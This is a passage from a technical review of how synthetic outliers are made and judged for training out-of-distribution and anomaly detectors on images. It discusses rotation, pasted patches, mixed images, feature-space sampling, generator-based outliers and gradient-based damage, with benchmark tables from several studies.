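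A classifier can also fail on an ordinary image. It would probably label a 6 rotated by 180° as a 9, which counts as a mistake. Its accuracy on such images would therefore be near zero, and graded labels would treat them as OOD even though they look like genuine 9s. The classifier may also fail on slightly noisy photographs that people recognise easily. Low accuracy then reflects a fragile classifier more than a change in content.

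Graded labels also don't account for differences between images, because they use one accuracy for each corruption and strength. A large yellow sunflower may remain obvious in fog that hides a mouse completely, but both images get the same target probability for the correct class. Using a separate accuracy for each class would reduce this problem, although images within a class would still differ.

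### Human judgement and outside knowledge

In practice, people often decide which transformations make sense. *Investigating the Semantic Robustness of CLIP-based Zero-Shot Anomaly Segmentation* needed objects that look the same after rotation, so it rotated each image by 45°, filled the empty corners and compared them with the original corners. It then selected classes using a threshold set by hand and a careful look at the classes that remained. The manual check was important because a bottle standing in front of a plain background would also pass the corner test, although it looks different when rotated.

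The transformations that help a network can differ from the ones people expect. In *Rotating spiders and reflecting dogs* (2021), researchers picked five CIFAR-100 classes that they expected to be insensitive to rotation, including crabs, sunflowers and clocks, and five that they expected to be sensitive, including houses and the sea. A model then learned how much rotation to use when training on each class. The results matched the researchers' expectations for eight classes, but the model used little rotation for clocks and more than expected for the sea. The model learned rotations that helped it classify images, so this doesn't prove that the researchers were wrong about how often these objects appear at an angle.

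Experts also disagree about how often animals appear upside down in photographs. Hermary and colleagues give animals as an example of things people rarely photograph that way. In *Enhancing Anomaly Detection Generalization through Knowledge Exposure*, Akhavan Anvari, Kashefi and colleagues (2024) say that cats commonly appear in various orientations and should count as normal when rotated. Both may be right about different collections of images, since cats lie on their backs more often than horses do.

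People may also miss differences that a density model can measure. *Score-based Outlier Generation via Controlling the Radon-Nikodym Derivative* (2026) describes a way to make an image generator produce outliers with unusually low likelihood. Its CIFAR-10 outliers have lower likelihood but still look consistent with the dataset, so a person checking them would probably call them in-distribution. That would be a mistake if the developer defines "outside" by density, but not if the developer defines it by what the image shows.

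Akhavan Anvari and colleagues replace the human judge with CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. For each class, they apply a range of transformations and compare CLIP's features for the original and transformed images. They treat the transformations that change the features least as harmless and use those that change them most to make outliers. By this measure, a quarter turn was harmless for fruit, but they used it to make outliers for buses, trains and motorcycles. For fruit, they made outliers by changing the colours.

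Using CLIP avoids the circularity because its knowledge comes from outside the training set. However, the check then measures what is unusual among the wide variety of pictures CLIP learned from, and the developer's own source may be much narrower. If a factory camera always photographs apples with the stem at the top, a sideways apple is unusual in that source, however common it is elsewhere. Ranking the transformations creates another problem, because the method labels the lowest-ranked ones as outliers even if every candidate leaves a class unchanged.

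## Whether artificial outliers resemble the ones met later

A synthetic outlier can be correctly labelled and still not help a detector find real outliers. Suppose a factory photographs bottles to find cracks. A photo with inverted colours is clearly outside the training distribution, but a cracked bottle has normal colours. A detector trained to reject inverted photos may learn to check the colours and miss the crack. The method's success therefore also depends on how well the transformation matches the process that produces real outliers.

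### What counts as a match

*Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023) uses two functions to describe how well artificial outliers match real anomalies. The developer applies the transformation t in training, while g turns a normal image into the kind of anomaly that appears when the detector is in use. The match is perfect if t and g are the same function, and close if they belong to the same family, as rotation and flipping do.

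This definition is exact only when the tester makes the anomalies. A crack can be seen as a change to an intact bottle, but a photograph of a bicycle is not made by altering one of a dog. With such outliers, researchers often judge how well the artificial ones match by whether the transformation improved detection, so saying that the transformation worked because it matched is circular. Yoo and colleagues avoid this circularity in part of their study by making the test anomalies themselves.

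They tested three detectors:

- A denoising autoencoder receives a transformed image and learns to reproduce the original. Its anomaly score for a new image is the squared difference between the image and the network's output.
- DeepSAD turns each image into a list of features f(x). Training pulls normal images towards a centre c and pushes transformed ones away by minimising ‖f(x) − c‖ + 1/‖f(t(x)) − c‖. The score is the squared distance from c.
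- An augmentation predictor names the transformation, as Golan and El-Yaniv's detector does.

The autoencoder and DeepSAD also have plain versions that never see a transformed image, so Yoo and colleagues could check whether artificial outliers helped at all. (The plain version of DeepSAD is called DeepSVDD.)

The study covers 420 tasks. In 360 of them, one class of a dataset is normal and another is anomalous, which gives 90 ordered pairs for each of four ten-class datasets. In the other 60, the anomalies are normal images that have been flipped upside down, had a patch erased or had their colours inverted. The images for these 60 tasks come from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and the ten digits in a set of house numbers.

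The table gives the denoising autoencoder's AUROC on CIFAR-10. The last row uses Golan and El-Yaniv's combination of rotations, flips and shifts.

| Transformation in training | Erased patches | Flipped images | Inverted colours | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a patch | 97.4% | 59.3% | 65.4% | 60.4% |
| Flipping | 77.1% | 86.5% | 77.2% | 69.1% |
| Inverting colours | 74.6% | 66.3% | 97.0% | 69.0% |
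| Combination | 81.3% | 72.6% | 72.4% | 62.1% |

All three detectors find each kind of artificial anomaly best when trained with the function that produced it. This is unsurprising, since they have practically trained on the test anomalies. The results for mismatched functions are more informative. A detector trained on erased patches finds new erased patches almost perfectly but is only slightly better than guessing on flipped images.

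No transformation is best for all three detectors when the anomalies are other classes. Flipping is best for the autoencoder, inversion is best for DeepSAD (by 0.4 percentage points), and the combination is best for the augmentation predictor, at 86.3%. The results therefore depend on the choice of detector as well as on the match between t and g.

The autoencoder's outputs show how it helps when artificial outliers resemble the real ones. With the digit 6 as normal and 9 as the anomaly, a plain autoencoder reproduces both digits well, and its AUROC is 54.9%. An autoencoder trained on rotated 6s learns to turn them upright. It also turns a 9 into a 6, so the output differs from the input and the AUROC rises to 90.3%. A rotated 6 is almost identical to the 9s that this detector has to find, but it would be a mislabelled outlier for a detector that should accept all ten digits.

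### When artificial outliers do harm

Training on artificial outliers that poorly match the real ones can be worse than training on none. Yoo and colleagues tried 13 transformations with the denoising autoencoder on erased-patch anomalies. The three that change a small area improved on the plain autoencoder, nine others made detection significantly worse, and blurring made no clear difference. With DeepSAD on inverted-colour anomalies, four transformations improved detection and five made it worse.

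Training with the right kind of anomaly can still reduce accuracy if the anomalies are too large. The erased patches in the test images averaged 19% of the image's width. Training with patches up to 40% wide improved the autoencoder, 50% made no clear difference, and 60% or more made it worse than the plain version.

On the 360 tasks with natural classes, rotation gave the largest improvement for both detectors that have a plain version, while blurring and colour changes made both worse. Repeating the autoencoder tests with 16 combinations of settings gave almost the same ranking.

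An improvement on average can hide a loss on particular outliers. With aeroplanes as the normal class, training DeepSAD on rotated aeroplanes improved its detection of birds, frogs and deer but worsened it for cars and trucks, which the version trained without rotated images had detected easily. Yoo and colleagues attribute this to the background. Cars and trucks usually stand on the ground, which already separates them from aeroplanes. Rotated aeroplanes have sky around them, so training on them directs the network towards detecting other images with sky, such as birds. This explains the result for birds better than the results for frogs and deer, which rarely appear against the sky.

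Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) had already studied this bias in *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, using labelled anomalies that covered only part of what the detector would meet, so the bias isn't limited to artificial outliers.

### Why small defects reverse the ranking

Rotation's success with natural classes doesn't carry over to factory inspection. Li, Sohn and colleagues (2021), in *CutPaste*, make outliers by cutting a small rectangle from a normal image and pasting it at a random place in the same image. They sometimes rotate the rectangle or alter its colours first. A network learns to distinguish the pasted images from untouched ones, and they then fit a Gaussian to its features for normal images. The anomaly score is

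½ · (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ),

where μ is the average feature vector of the normal images and Σ describes how their features vary. An image gets a high score if its features are far from the average in a direction in which normal images vary little.

The table compares three training tasks on the industrial photographs of MVTec AD and on one-class CIFAR-10.

| Training task | AUROC on MVTec AD | AUROC on CIFAR-10 |
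|---|---|---|
| Recognise rotation | 73.1% | 91.3% |
| Recognise an erased patch | 71.3% | 60.2% |
| Recognise a pasted patch | 90.9% | 69.4% |

Li and colleagues suspect that rotation teaches a network about whole objects but little about continuity and repetition. A crack interrupts a surface and a broken wire interrupts a grid, but neither changes the object's overall layout. A pasted patch causes a similar interruption because lines and textures stop at its edge. In CIFAR-10, by contrast, frogs differ from dogs in overall shape rather than in the number of broken lines.

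Invariance explains only some of rotation's failures on MVTec AD. Rotation has an AUROC of 35.8% on screws, which lie at any angle, but its AUROC is also low, at 71.8%, on capsules, which all lie the same way.

The contents of the patch matter as well as its size. Filling the rectangle with grey gives an AUROC of 71.3%, random colours give 76.1%, and a piece of the same image gives 90.9%. A network can find a grey rectangle by its flat colour, without learning anything useful for finding cracks. A pasted piece has realistic colours and texture, so the network has to learn how the piece fits its surroundings.

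The best patch shape varies with the product. Long, thin patches raise the AUROC on screws from 54.4% to 83.7% but lower it on cables from 87.1% to 78.8%. Li and colleagues avoid choosing by training one network to recognise both shapes as separate classes, which gives an average AUROC of 95.2%. A developer who doesn't know what defects to expect would be sensible to use several kinds of outlier.

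### Whether outliers have to look real

The pasted patches are crude imitations of defects. When Li and colleagues plotted the network's features, those of the pasted images barely overlapped with those of real defects, yet the detector separated both from normal images. This is partly because their scoring method measures distance from normal images in any direction, so a real defect doesn't have to move the features the same way a pasted patch does. Artificial outliers can therefore be enough if they make the same kind of change as real defects, even if they don't look much like them.

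*Synthesis4AD* (2026), a paper on three-dimensional inspection, treats realism as a prerequisite for artificial outliers because unrealistic changes can teach a network misleading cues.

A test on real factory images suggests that the answer depends on how the detector uses the outliers. In *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers*, Wahyudi, Paxton and colleagues (2026) studied reusable containers, which show wear and discolouration even when acceptable. They trained a linear classifier on the features of a fixed pretrained network. Its only examples of damage were artificial defects, made by blending textures into irregular patches.

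They also measured how closely these defects matched real ones. Let d_real be the average difference in features between defective and acceptable images, and d_syn the average change that adding an artificial defect causes. The angle between them is

θ = arccos[ (d_syn · d_real) / (‖d_syn‖ · ‖d_real‖) ].

An angle of 0° means real and artificial defects change the features in the same direction, and 90° means the changes are unrelated.

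| Images | Angle between artificial and real defects | AUROC with artificial defects only | AUROC with 10% of the real defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec AD textures | 42° | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| MVTec AD objects | 65° | 87% | 89% |
| Containers | 73° | 70% | 88% |

With some real defects in training, the classifier does about equally well on objects and containers, so the gap between 87% and 70% is more likely to come from the artificial defects than from containers being harder to inspect. The angles, 65° for objects and 73° for containers, differ more once the variation among real defects is subtracted. Two halves of the real container defects are 23° apart, so the artificial ones add 50°. For MVTec AD objects, they add only 28°. Three groups of images are too few to establish a general relationship.

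Three other detectors, which don't treat artificial defects as labelled examples of damage, reached 87% to 90% on the containers with no real defects. DRAEM, for instance, learns to reconstruct a clean image and to locate the artificial defect. When Wahyudi and colleagues gave the linear classifier the kind of defects DRAEM uses, it reached only 65%. They conclude that for the three detectors, artificial defects apparently only need to differ from acceptable images. The comparison isn't a clean test of this, because these detectors also train much more of the network than a linear classifier does.

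If developers can't imitate a kind of defect, they can compensate by adding a few real examples to the training data. In *ISP-AD* (2025), a dataset for industrial inspection, models trained on artificial defects generalised better in one imaging set-up, whose real defects share small, point-like features with the artificial ones. In another set-up, the developers couldn't imitate marks that a squeegee leaves over a larger area. Adding nine real area defects to the training data raised the Matthews correlation coefficient by 0.21, to 0.91.

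### The charge of illusory progress

If the match matters this much, a researcher can make a method look better by choosing the transformation after seeing the test results. In the CutPaste figures, rotation averages 82.2% over CIFAR-10 and MVTec AD, and pasted patches average 80.2%. Choosing the better of the two for each dataset would raise the reported average to 91.1% without improving either method.

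Yoo and colleagues argue that choices of this kind create an illusion of progress. One of their examples is outlier exposure, where researchers have used 80 Million Tiny Images as outliers for CIFAR-10 but a larger version of ImageNet for tests on ImageNet. They also cite a paper that used CutMix to make outliers for most datasets but used real medical images for three medical ones. These choices may be reasonable, but they make it unfair to compare the results with those of methods that use one setting throughout.

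Researchers working with other kinds of data have made the same complaint. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2026), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection (Abstract Reprint)*, say that many recent studies of anomalies in networks of linked items severely overestimate performance because they use labels to choose settings. *FLASH* (2026) points out a related problem in industrial tests. Most of them set the decision threshold using real anomalies, which a factory doesn't have if it hasn't yet seen a defect.

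Choosing a transformation to suit the task is cheating only when the choice depends on information that a developer wouldn't have. A factory manager knows before any test that the detector should find scratches rather than objects of another kind, and this is enough reason to prefer pasted patches to rotation.

Domain knowledge about real defects may not be enough to design useful artificial ones. Wahyudi and colleagues measured the size of real container defects and made artificial ones that covered the same share of the image, placed mostly on the container instead of the background. None of the three detectors did better with these than with its standard artificial defects, and one of them, SuperSimpleNet, fell to 42% because the patches were too small for it. A closer imitation therefore does not necessarily help, although even these defects were far from the real ones in feature space.

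### Learning from unlabelled images in use

A developer may be able to collect images from the place where the detector will work, even if nobody has labelled them. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, show that these images can replace artificial outliers. Suppose a share α of them are outliers from an unknown distribution o, and the rest follow the training distribution p. The unlabelled images then follow the mixture

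u(x) = (1 − α) · p(x) + α · o(x).

Dividing by p(x) gives

u(x)/p(x) = (1 − α) + α · o(x)/p(x).

The best detector ranks images by o(x)/p(x), their frequency among real outliers divided by their frequency among normal images. The formula shows that u(x)/p(x) gives the same ranking for any α above zero. With α = 10%, an image that never occurs among outliers scores 0.9, one equally common in both groups scores 1, and one 50 times as common among outliers scores 5.9. A developer can train an ordinary classifier to distinguish the training images from the unlabelled ones and use its output as the score. In effect, u becomes the reference distribution, and it matches the real outliers without anyone having to guess what they look like.

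This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems of Fang and colleagues, whose algorithms receive only in-distribution images.

Scott and Blanchard compared this approach with flagging points of low density on three standard non-image datasets. On one, called splice, the outliers often fell where normal data were dense. Flagging low density had an AUROC of 42.5%, worse than guessing, while the classifier reached 94.6%. Half of the unlabelled examples in that test were outliers, far more than most factories would see. On another dataset, with 10% outliers, flagging low density reached 82.4% and the classifier 89.3%.

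The method is harder to use when outliers are rare. If the false alarm rate is exactly on target, the excess share of outliers missed can be up to 1/α times the classifier's excess error on the unlabelled data, where α is the share of outliers in that data. With α = 1%, an excess error of 0.1 percentage points could mean missing 10 percentage points more of the outliers than necessary.

If the unlabelled images contain no outliers, the classifier is trained to separate two identical distributions, and its decisions could be arbitrary. Scott and Blanchard therefore add a small share of artificial outliers to the unlabelled data. These determine the result when there are no real outliers and have little influence when there are many. Scott and Blanchard use uniform noise but note that any other distribution would work, so a developer could add transformed images instead.

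The method also assumes that normal images in use still follow p. If the factory installs a new camera, the classifier can separate the two sets by colour or sharpness and may then flag every image from the new camera. Those would be false alarms for a developer who cares only about what an image shows.

### Tuning the transformation without labels

Unlabelled images can also help a developer adjust artificial outliers. *End-to-End Augmentation Hyperparameter Tuning for Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu, 2023) presents ST-SSAD, a method that darkens a soft-edged patch of adjustable size, proportions and angle in a normal image. The method alternates between training the detector on the current patches and changing the patches so that normal and artificial images together look more like an unlabelled set that includes real anomalies.

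To measure the similarity, the program computes features for all the images and scales them to a fixed total spread. It then averages this quantity over the unlabelled images:

½ · (‖z − μ_normal‖ + ‖z − μ_artificial‖)

Here z is the feature vector of an unlabelled image, and the two μ's are the average features of the normal training images and the artificial outliers. Suppose the features are single numbers before scaling, with a normal training image at 0 and an artificial outlier at 2. The unlabelled set contains a normal image at 0 and an anomaly. The loss is 1.00 if the anomaly is at 2, 1.15 if it is at 3, and 1.21 if it is at 1. The program therefore reduces the loss by moving the artificial outliers towards the anomaly, even though no label identifies it.

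The method had mixed results, and was the best of nine methods on nine of the 23 kinds of defect tested in cables, carpets, grids and tiles. On carpets with the wrong colour it reached an AUROC of 93.8%, compared with 71.6% for the next best. But it reached only 55.4% on oil stains on tiles, where patches with randomly chosen settings reached 83.7%. Oil stains are brighter than the tile, and the program can only darken. On metal contamination in carpets its AUROC was 7.6%, so it ranked nearly all the contaminated carpets as more normal than clean ones, which a developer without labels could not have noticed.

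Tuning's overall advantage over randomly chosen patches was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07). The evidence for tuning was stronger on images of house numbers, where the program adjusted the angle of a rotation and had the highest AUROC in 16 of 18 tasks. Tuning can find a good setting for a transformation, but only if that type of transformation suits the outliers. *TSA on AutoPilot*, by Deforce, Lee and colleagues, lets the program choose the type of transformation as well as its setting, though for time series instead of images.

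*DuoAD* (2026) uses unlabelled images to choose transformations that keep an image normal, rather than ones that create outliers. It accepts a transformation if a pretrained network's features stay coherent under it, then adds the transformed images to its normal examples. This could help a developer rule out harmless transformations when making outliers, but it doesn't show which of the others produce images that resemble real defects. CSI's measure of OOD-ness has the same limit because it uses only in-distribution images.

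### Choosing between finished detectors

A developer could instead train several detectors, each with different outliers, and then choose one. *AUCp* (2026) selects a detector by computing the AUROC as if imperfect labels were correct. For example, if the developer labels every unlabelled image an outlier, but only 20% are outliers and the rest follow p, a detector with a true AUROC of 90% gets 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%, and one with a true AUROC of 70% gets 54%. The better detector still ranks first, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to four, so the developer needs more images to measure it reliably. In tests with four self-supervised methods on seven medical datasets, *AUCp* found this kind of selection more reliable than choosing the model with the lowest reconstruction error.

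A developer who has no unlabelled anomalies can test candidate detectors on artificial ones. Fung, Qiu and colleagues (*Model Selection of Anomaly Detectors in the Absence of Labeled Validation Data*, 2023) tried this with ten pretrained networks on 329 tasks. They made artificial anomalies by pasting patches or using an image generator to blend pairs of normal images. For each task, they chose the network with the highest AUROC on the artificial anomalies and checked whether it was also best on real ones.

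The blended images worked well for birds and flowers, where the real anomalies were other species. Testing networks on these images identified the best one for 109 of 200 bird species and 62 of 102 flowers, whereas always choosing the largest network would have been right for 32 bird species and 49 flowers. Random photographs from another dataset were less useful here, because nearly every network detected them almost perfectly.

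On industrial defects, the selection did little better than chance. Selection with either blended images or pasted patches identified the best network for only two of the 15 categories in MVTec AD, while a random choice among ten networks would be right for 1.5 on average. Always using the largest network was right for four, with an average AUROC of 73.3%, compared with 71.7% for selection with pasted patches and 70.6% with blended images. Fung and colleagues found that real defects often overlap with normal images in the networks' features, which makes them hard to detect. *A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), which looks for faults in the interior sounds of electric cars, cautions more generally that validation on artificial anomalies can mislead when the real ones differ significantly from them.

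## Making outliers without a fixed list of transformations

A developer who makes outliers by rotation treats every image the same way, whether it shows a bottle or a bus. Other methods use the training images, or a network trained on them, to choose where to place the outliers. Each of these methods still relies on some definition of "outside", and each can produce mislabelled outliers for different reasons.

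### Mixing images of several classes

The simplest of these methods averages training images pixel by pixel. Zhao, Cao and Lin, in *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data*, usually average ten randomly chosen images. They use a version of the task-based definition of out-of-distribution, under which a blend of frogs, ships and trucks is an outlier because it no longer belongs to any of those classes.

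They then fine-tune an already trained classifier. For each mix, the program picks one of the classes that went into it, y, and adds the loss

−log(1 − f_y(x′)),

where f_y(x′) is the probability the classifier assigns to class y for the mix x′. If the classifier is 91% sure that the mix shows a frog and the program picks "frog", the loss is 2.41. At 10% it is 0.11.

If the network can't tell which classes are in a mix, it does best to predict an equal probability for every class, as in outlier exposure. If it could tell, it would do best to put all the probability on the missing classes. It would then confidently classify a mix of nine CIFAR-10 classes as the tenth, which is the opposite of what the developer wants. Ten superimposed photographs are probably too blurred for this to happen often.

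Zhao and colleagues also argue that a mix of up to 1,000 images will almost never contain all the classes. Their proof wrongly assumes that random draws make every way of dividing the images among the classes equally likely. Ten draws from ten equally common classes include 6.5 classes on average, whereas their calculation makes four the most likely number. Fifty draws include all ten about 95% of the time. The mistake matters little, because a mix of all ten classes just pushes the network towards equal probabilities.

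Mislabelled outliers are most likely when the program mixes too few images. Zhao and colleagues observe that mixes of five still resemble the original images. Detection improved as the number rose, but had almost stopped improving by 20. But averaging ten unrelated images cuts the contrast to about a third, so with larger mixes the network might learn to reject flat, grey pictures instead of unfamiliar objects.

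For a CIFAR-10 classifier, fine-tuning on mixes raised the average AUROC over eight OOD datasets from 78.7% to 82.4%, while CSI reached 79.2%. Outlier exposure reached only 78.1%, but in this test its outliers were noisy training images instead of the varied photographs it normally uses.

Zhao and colleagues also replaced the mixes with rotated images or Gaussian noise and kept the rest of the training the same. Mixing gave the best results and rotation the worst, which they attribute to rotated images still being in-distribution. This is one of the few controlled comparisons with a simple transformation, but the loss puts rotation at a disadvantage because it trains the network not to classify an upside-down dog as a dog, which CSI avoids.

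### Changing the weights instead of the image

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Implicit Outlier Transformation*, start with outliers the developer already has, such as photographs from another dataset, and search for changes that make them harder to detect. They never produce the changed images. Instead they alter the network's weights, because for any single layer

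W(I + αA) · z = W · (I + αA)z.

Here z is the layer's input, W is its weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, A describes the change and α sets its strength. The left side applies altered weights to the original input, and the right side applies the original weights to an altered input. For example, weights of 2 and 1 turn the input (1, 3) into 5. Raising the first weight to 3 gives 6, and so does keeping the original weights and raising the first input value to 1.5.

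The equivalence is exact for one layer. The paper's theorem extends it back to the pixels by assuming that every weight matrix is invertible. They can't all be invertible in a classifier that reduces 3,072 colour values to ten logits, so some weight changes may correspond to features that no image would produce.

Training repeats two steps:

1. For a batch of borrowed outliers, the program finds a small weight change that makes the network do as badly as possible. It measures this by regret, the outlier exposure loss minus the lowest loss that any network could achieve on the same altered outliers. Calculating that minimum would take too long, so the program estimates the regret from a gradient.
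2. It applies the weight change, calculates the outlier exposure loss, and updates the original weights to reduce that loss together with the usual loss on ID images.

This resembles the game that El-Yaniv and Nisenson analyse, with an opponent who can choose only distributions reachable by a limited change to the weights. Everything within the opponent's reach is treated as outside the training distribution. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and consider it reasonable because nothing in their objective pulls the altered outliers towards the training data. But the objective doesn't keep them away from it either. The search favours outliers that the network classifies confidently, and one that had effectively become a frog would qualify. The developer couldn't see the mistake because the method produces no image.

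The reported gains are large, at least over ordinary outlier exposure. The share of OOD images accepted at the usual threshold (FPR95) fell by an average of 7.3 points for CIFAR-10, 20.3 for CIFAR-100 and 14.0 for ImageNet.

### Sampling in feature space

Some methods create outliers directly among a network's features, without any borrowed images. An influential example, VOS ("virtual outlier synthesis"), fits a Gaussian to the features of each class and samples from its tails. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis*, argue that real features rarely form such simple clouds. Their own method, GCOS, works as follows:

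1. For each class, the program calculates the average feature vector μ and the directions in which the features vary. It sets aside the main directions, which together account for at least 90% of the variance, and keeps the rest, in which the class hardly varies.
2. It makes an outlier by moving a distance α from the average along one of these remaining directions, v, or along their average: z = μ + αv.
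3. It chooses α so that the outlier is about as unusual as the most unusual training images. The score must lie between the 95th and 99th percentiles of the scores of held-out images.

The score adds up the squared deviation in every direction, divided by the variance λ_i in that direction:

S(z) = Σ_i ((z − μ) · v_i)² / λ_i

If a network has 128 features that follow a Gaussian, the 95th and 99th percentiles of the score are about 155 and 168. An outlier displaced in only one direction must be 12.5 to 13 standard deviations from the average to reach those scores. A real image with the same score usually deviates by only about 1.1 standard deviations in each direction. The outliers therefore have the same total score as unusual training images, but their deviation is concentrated in one direction instead of spread across many.

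GCOS defines the outside by density, using features instead of pixels. By definition, about 4% of held-out ID images score between the two percentiles. If some of these images also deviate mainly in one direction, the outliers near them are mislabelled. This is possible because real features aren't Gaussian. Le Lan and Dinh's objection about scale also applies, because the network determines how its features are scaled and keeps changing them during training, which moves the boundary.

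### Asking an image generator

*Non-Linear Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila, 2024) presents NCIS, a method that turns unusual points into images. NCIS uses Stable Diffusion, a large pretrained model that generates images from text. Stable Diffusion represents each word of a prompt as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and also accepts embeddings that match no word.

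For each training image, the program starts from the embedding of the class name, such as "dog", and adjusts it in three steps to make Stable Diffusion more likely to generate that image. A second network then maps the embeddings into a space where those of each class form a simpler shape, so that a Gaussian fits them better. This network preserves volume, so mapping a point in either direction doesn't change the density. The program samples an unlikely point from the Gaussian, maps it back to an embedding e′ and prompts Stable Diffusion with "a high-quality image of a e′".

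This again uses the density reading, now in the generator's own prompt space. But the generator may still draw an ordinary dog from an unlikely embedding. Doorenbos and colleagues identify a related problem in Dream-OOD, an earlier method that learns a separate space for the training images. A point that counts as ID in that space may make the generator draw an OOD image, and vice versa. They also report that detectors trained on generated outliers become biased towards low-level image statistics, a bias they reduce by altering the training images.

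Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources*, accept that a generator will sometimes produce ID content and try to limit the damage. They generate artificial images from two separate groups of inputs, one standing in for the training data and the other for outliers, and train the network to tell the two apart. At the same time, they train it to give real training images features similar to those of the first group. If an artificial "outlier" looks like a dog, the network contrasts it mainly with other artificial images, not with real dogs. The method requires the two artificial groups to have disjoint supports, so the developer still has to keep one distribution outside another.

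Recent generator methods are designed to produce outliers closer to the training data. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that existing synthetic outliers are often too far from the training data to teach subtle distinctions. *Synthesizing Near-Boundary OOD Samples for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines an image generator with a language model that can interpret images, and uses the resulting pictures to fine-tune CLIP. Outliers this close to the training data are easier to mislabel, because a smaller error in generation can produce an image that belongs to the training distribution.

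Karzanov and Detyniecki compared feature-space and generator methods on four datasets. The outliers were digits in the wrong colour, unfamiliar dog breeds similar to the familiar ones, defective industrial products from MVTec AD, and photographs of eyes with unfamiliar diseases. The table gives AUROC.

| Source of outliers | Digits | Dogs | Products | Eyes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% |
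| VOS (feature space) | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% |
| GCOS (feature space) | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% |
| Dream-OOD (generator) | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% |
| NCIS (generator) | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% |

GCOS has the highest average and avoids the computation needed to generate images, but NCIS does slightly better on industrial products. Compared with using no outliers, VOS lowered AUROC by 14.5 points on the products, and Dream-OOD lowered it by 9.4 points on the dogs.

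### Regmi's method: damaging the pixels that matter

Regmi (2026), in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, goes back to altering training images, but lets the classifier decide where to alter each one. The aim is to destroy what makes a bird a bird and leave the background alone. The main version has four steps:

1. Calculate the gradient G of the correct class's logit with respect to every colour value. It shows how strongly a small change in each value would affect the logit.
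2. Keep the largest gradients, usually the top 10% by size, and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply what remains by a strength α and add it to the image: x′ = x + αG.
4. Train the network to classify the original image correctly and to give every class the same probability for x′.

Suppose α is 30, colours run from 0 to 1, and the gradient is 0.02 at a pixel on the beak and 0.001 at a pixel in the water. The beak pixel changes by 0.6, enough to ruin it. The water pixel changes by only 0.03, and the second step probably removes that change.

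Adding the gradient tends to raise the logit of the correct class. The network therefore becomes more confident that the damaged picture shows a bird, which makes the picture a hard outlier. Subtracting the gradient does similar damage but lowers the logit. Replacing addition with subtraction reduced AUROC on unfamiliar car models from 91.9% to 86.3%.

During training, Regmi also standardises the network's features for each image by subtracting their average, dividing by their standard deviation and multiplying by 0.5. This gives all feature vectors the same length, which is meant to curb overconfidence.

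The method defines "outside" by the task, so an image counts as outside once it has lost the features that define its class. The network that identifies those features is still learning, and Regmi notes that early in training it may fail to produce true outliers. The results also depend on α, the strength of the transformation. In a test on photographs of birds, outliers made with α = 1 overlapped heavily with the training images in feature space. The best results came from starting α at 300, when the gradients are still unreliable, and gradually reducing it to 30.

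A more worrying error could occur if the network recognises water birds by the water. The largest gradients would then be in the background, so the program would damage the water and label an intact bird as an outlier. Regmi assumes that gradients are larger on the object. The published examples, from late in training, show altered birds, but there are too few to tell how often the program damages the wrong part.

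### Misleading backgrounds and similar classes

The paper's main tests are designed to be difficult in this way. The Waterbirds dataset consists of cut-out birds placed on new backgrounds, so that about 90% of water birds appear over water and land birds over land. The OOD images are backgrounds with no bird. In CelebA, a set of face photographs, the classifier has to recognise grey hair, which is associated with men in the training data. The OOD images show bald men. A network that relies on these spurious correlations will confidently classify an empty background or a bald man's face.

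Two other tests use classes that are very similar to each other. In one, the classifier learns 90 types of aircraft, and the detector has to flag the ten types left out of training. The other does the same with cars, with 150 models in training and 46 left out. The table gives AUROC for all four tests and, for comparison, results for CIFAR classifiers tested on several other datasets.

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | Aircraft | Cars | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
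|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 77.2% | 82.5% | 80.5% | 87.1% | 91.1% | 78.5% |
| Rotation prediction | 85.3% | 83.3% | 82.0% | 85.0% | 96.4% | 88.1% |
| VOS | 78.7% | 82.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% | 92.0% | 81.4% |
| Outlier exposure | 92.6% | 70.2% | 82.9% | 85.6% | 92.8% | 86.8% |
| Regmi's method | 97.5% | 86.5% | 89.8% | 91.9% | 98.3% | 91.4% |

The biggest improvement is on Waterbirds, where the detector accepted 11.4% of the empty backgrounds, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary classifier. This makes sense because the outliers keep the backgrounds that misled the classifier. Outlier exposure used pictures of cars, which don't have those backgrounds, and accepted 33.3%. Similar classes are still hard to tell apart, and even with Regmi's method the detector accepted 40.8% of the unfamiliar car models and 47.9% of the unfamiliar aircraft.

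Classification accuracy hardly changed on most datasets, but it rose from 92.7% to 94.2% on cars. On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, the average AUROC was 94.0%, compared with 90.4% for Dream-OOD and 90.3% for rotation prediction.

Regmi presents the method as requiring no external data, which is true of the outliers. But only the CIFAR networks are trained from scratch. For the bird, face, aircraft and car tests, training starts from a network pretrained on ImageNet. ImageNet contains many images of birds and vehicles, so the pretraining probably helps put the largest gradients in the right place.

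### The recipes under equal conditions

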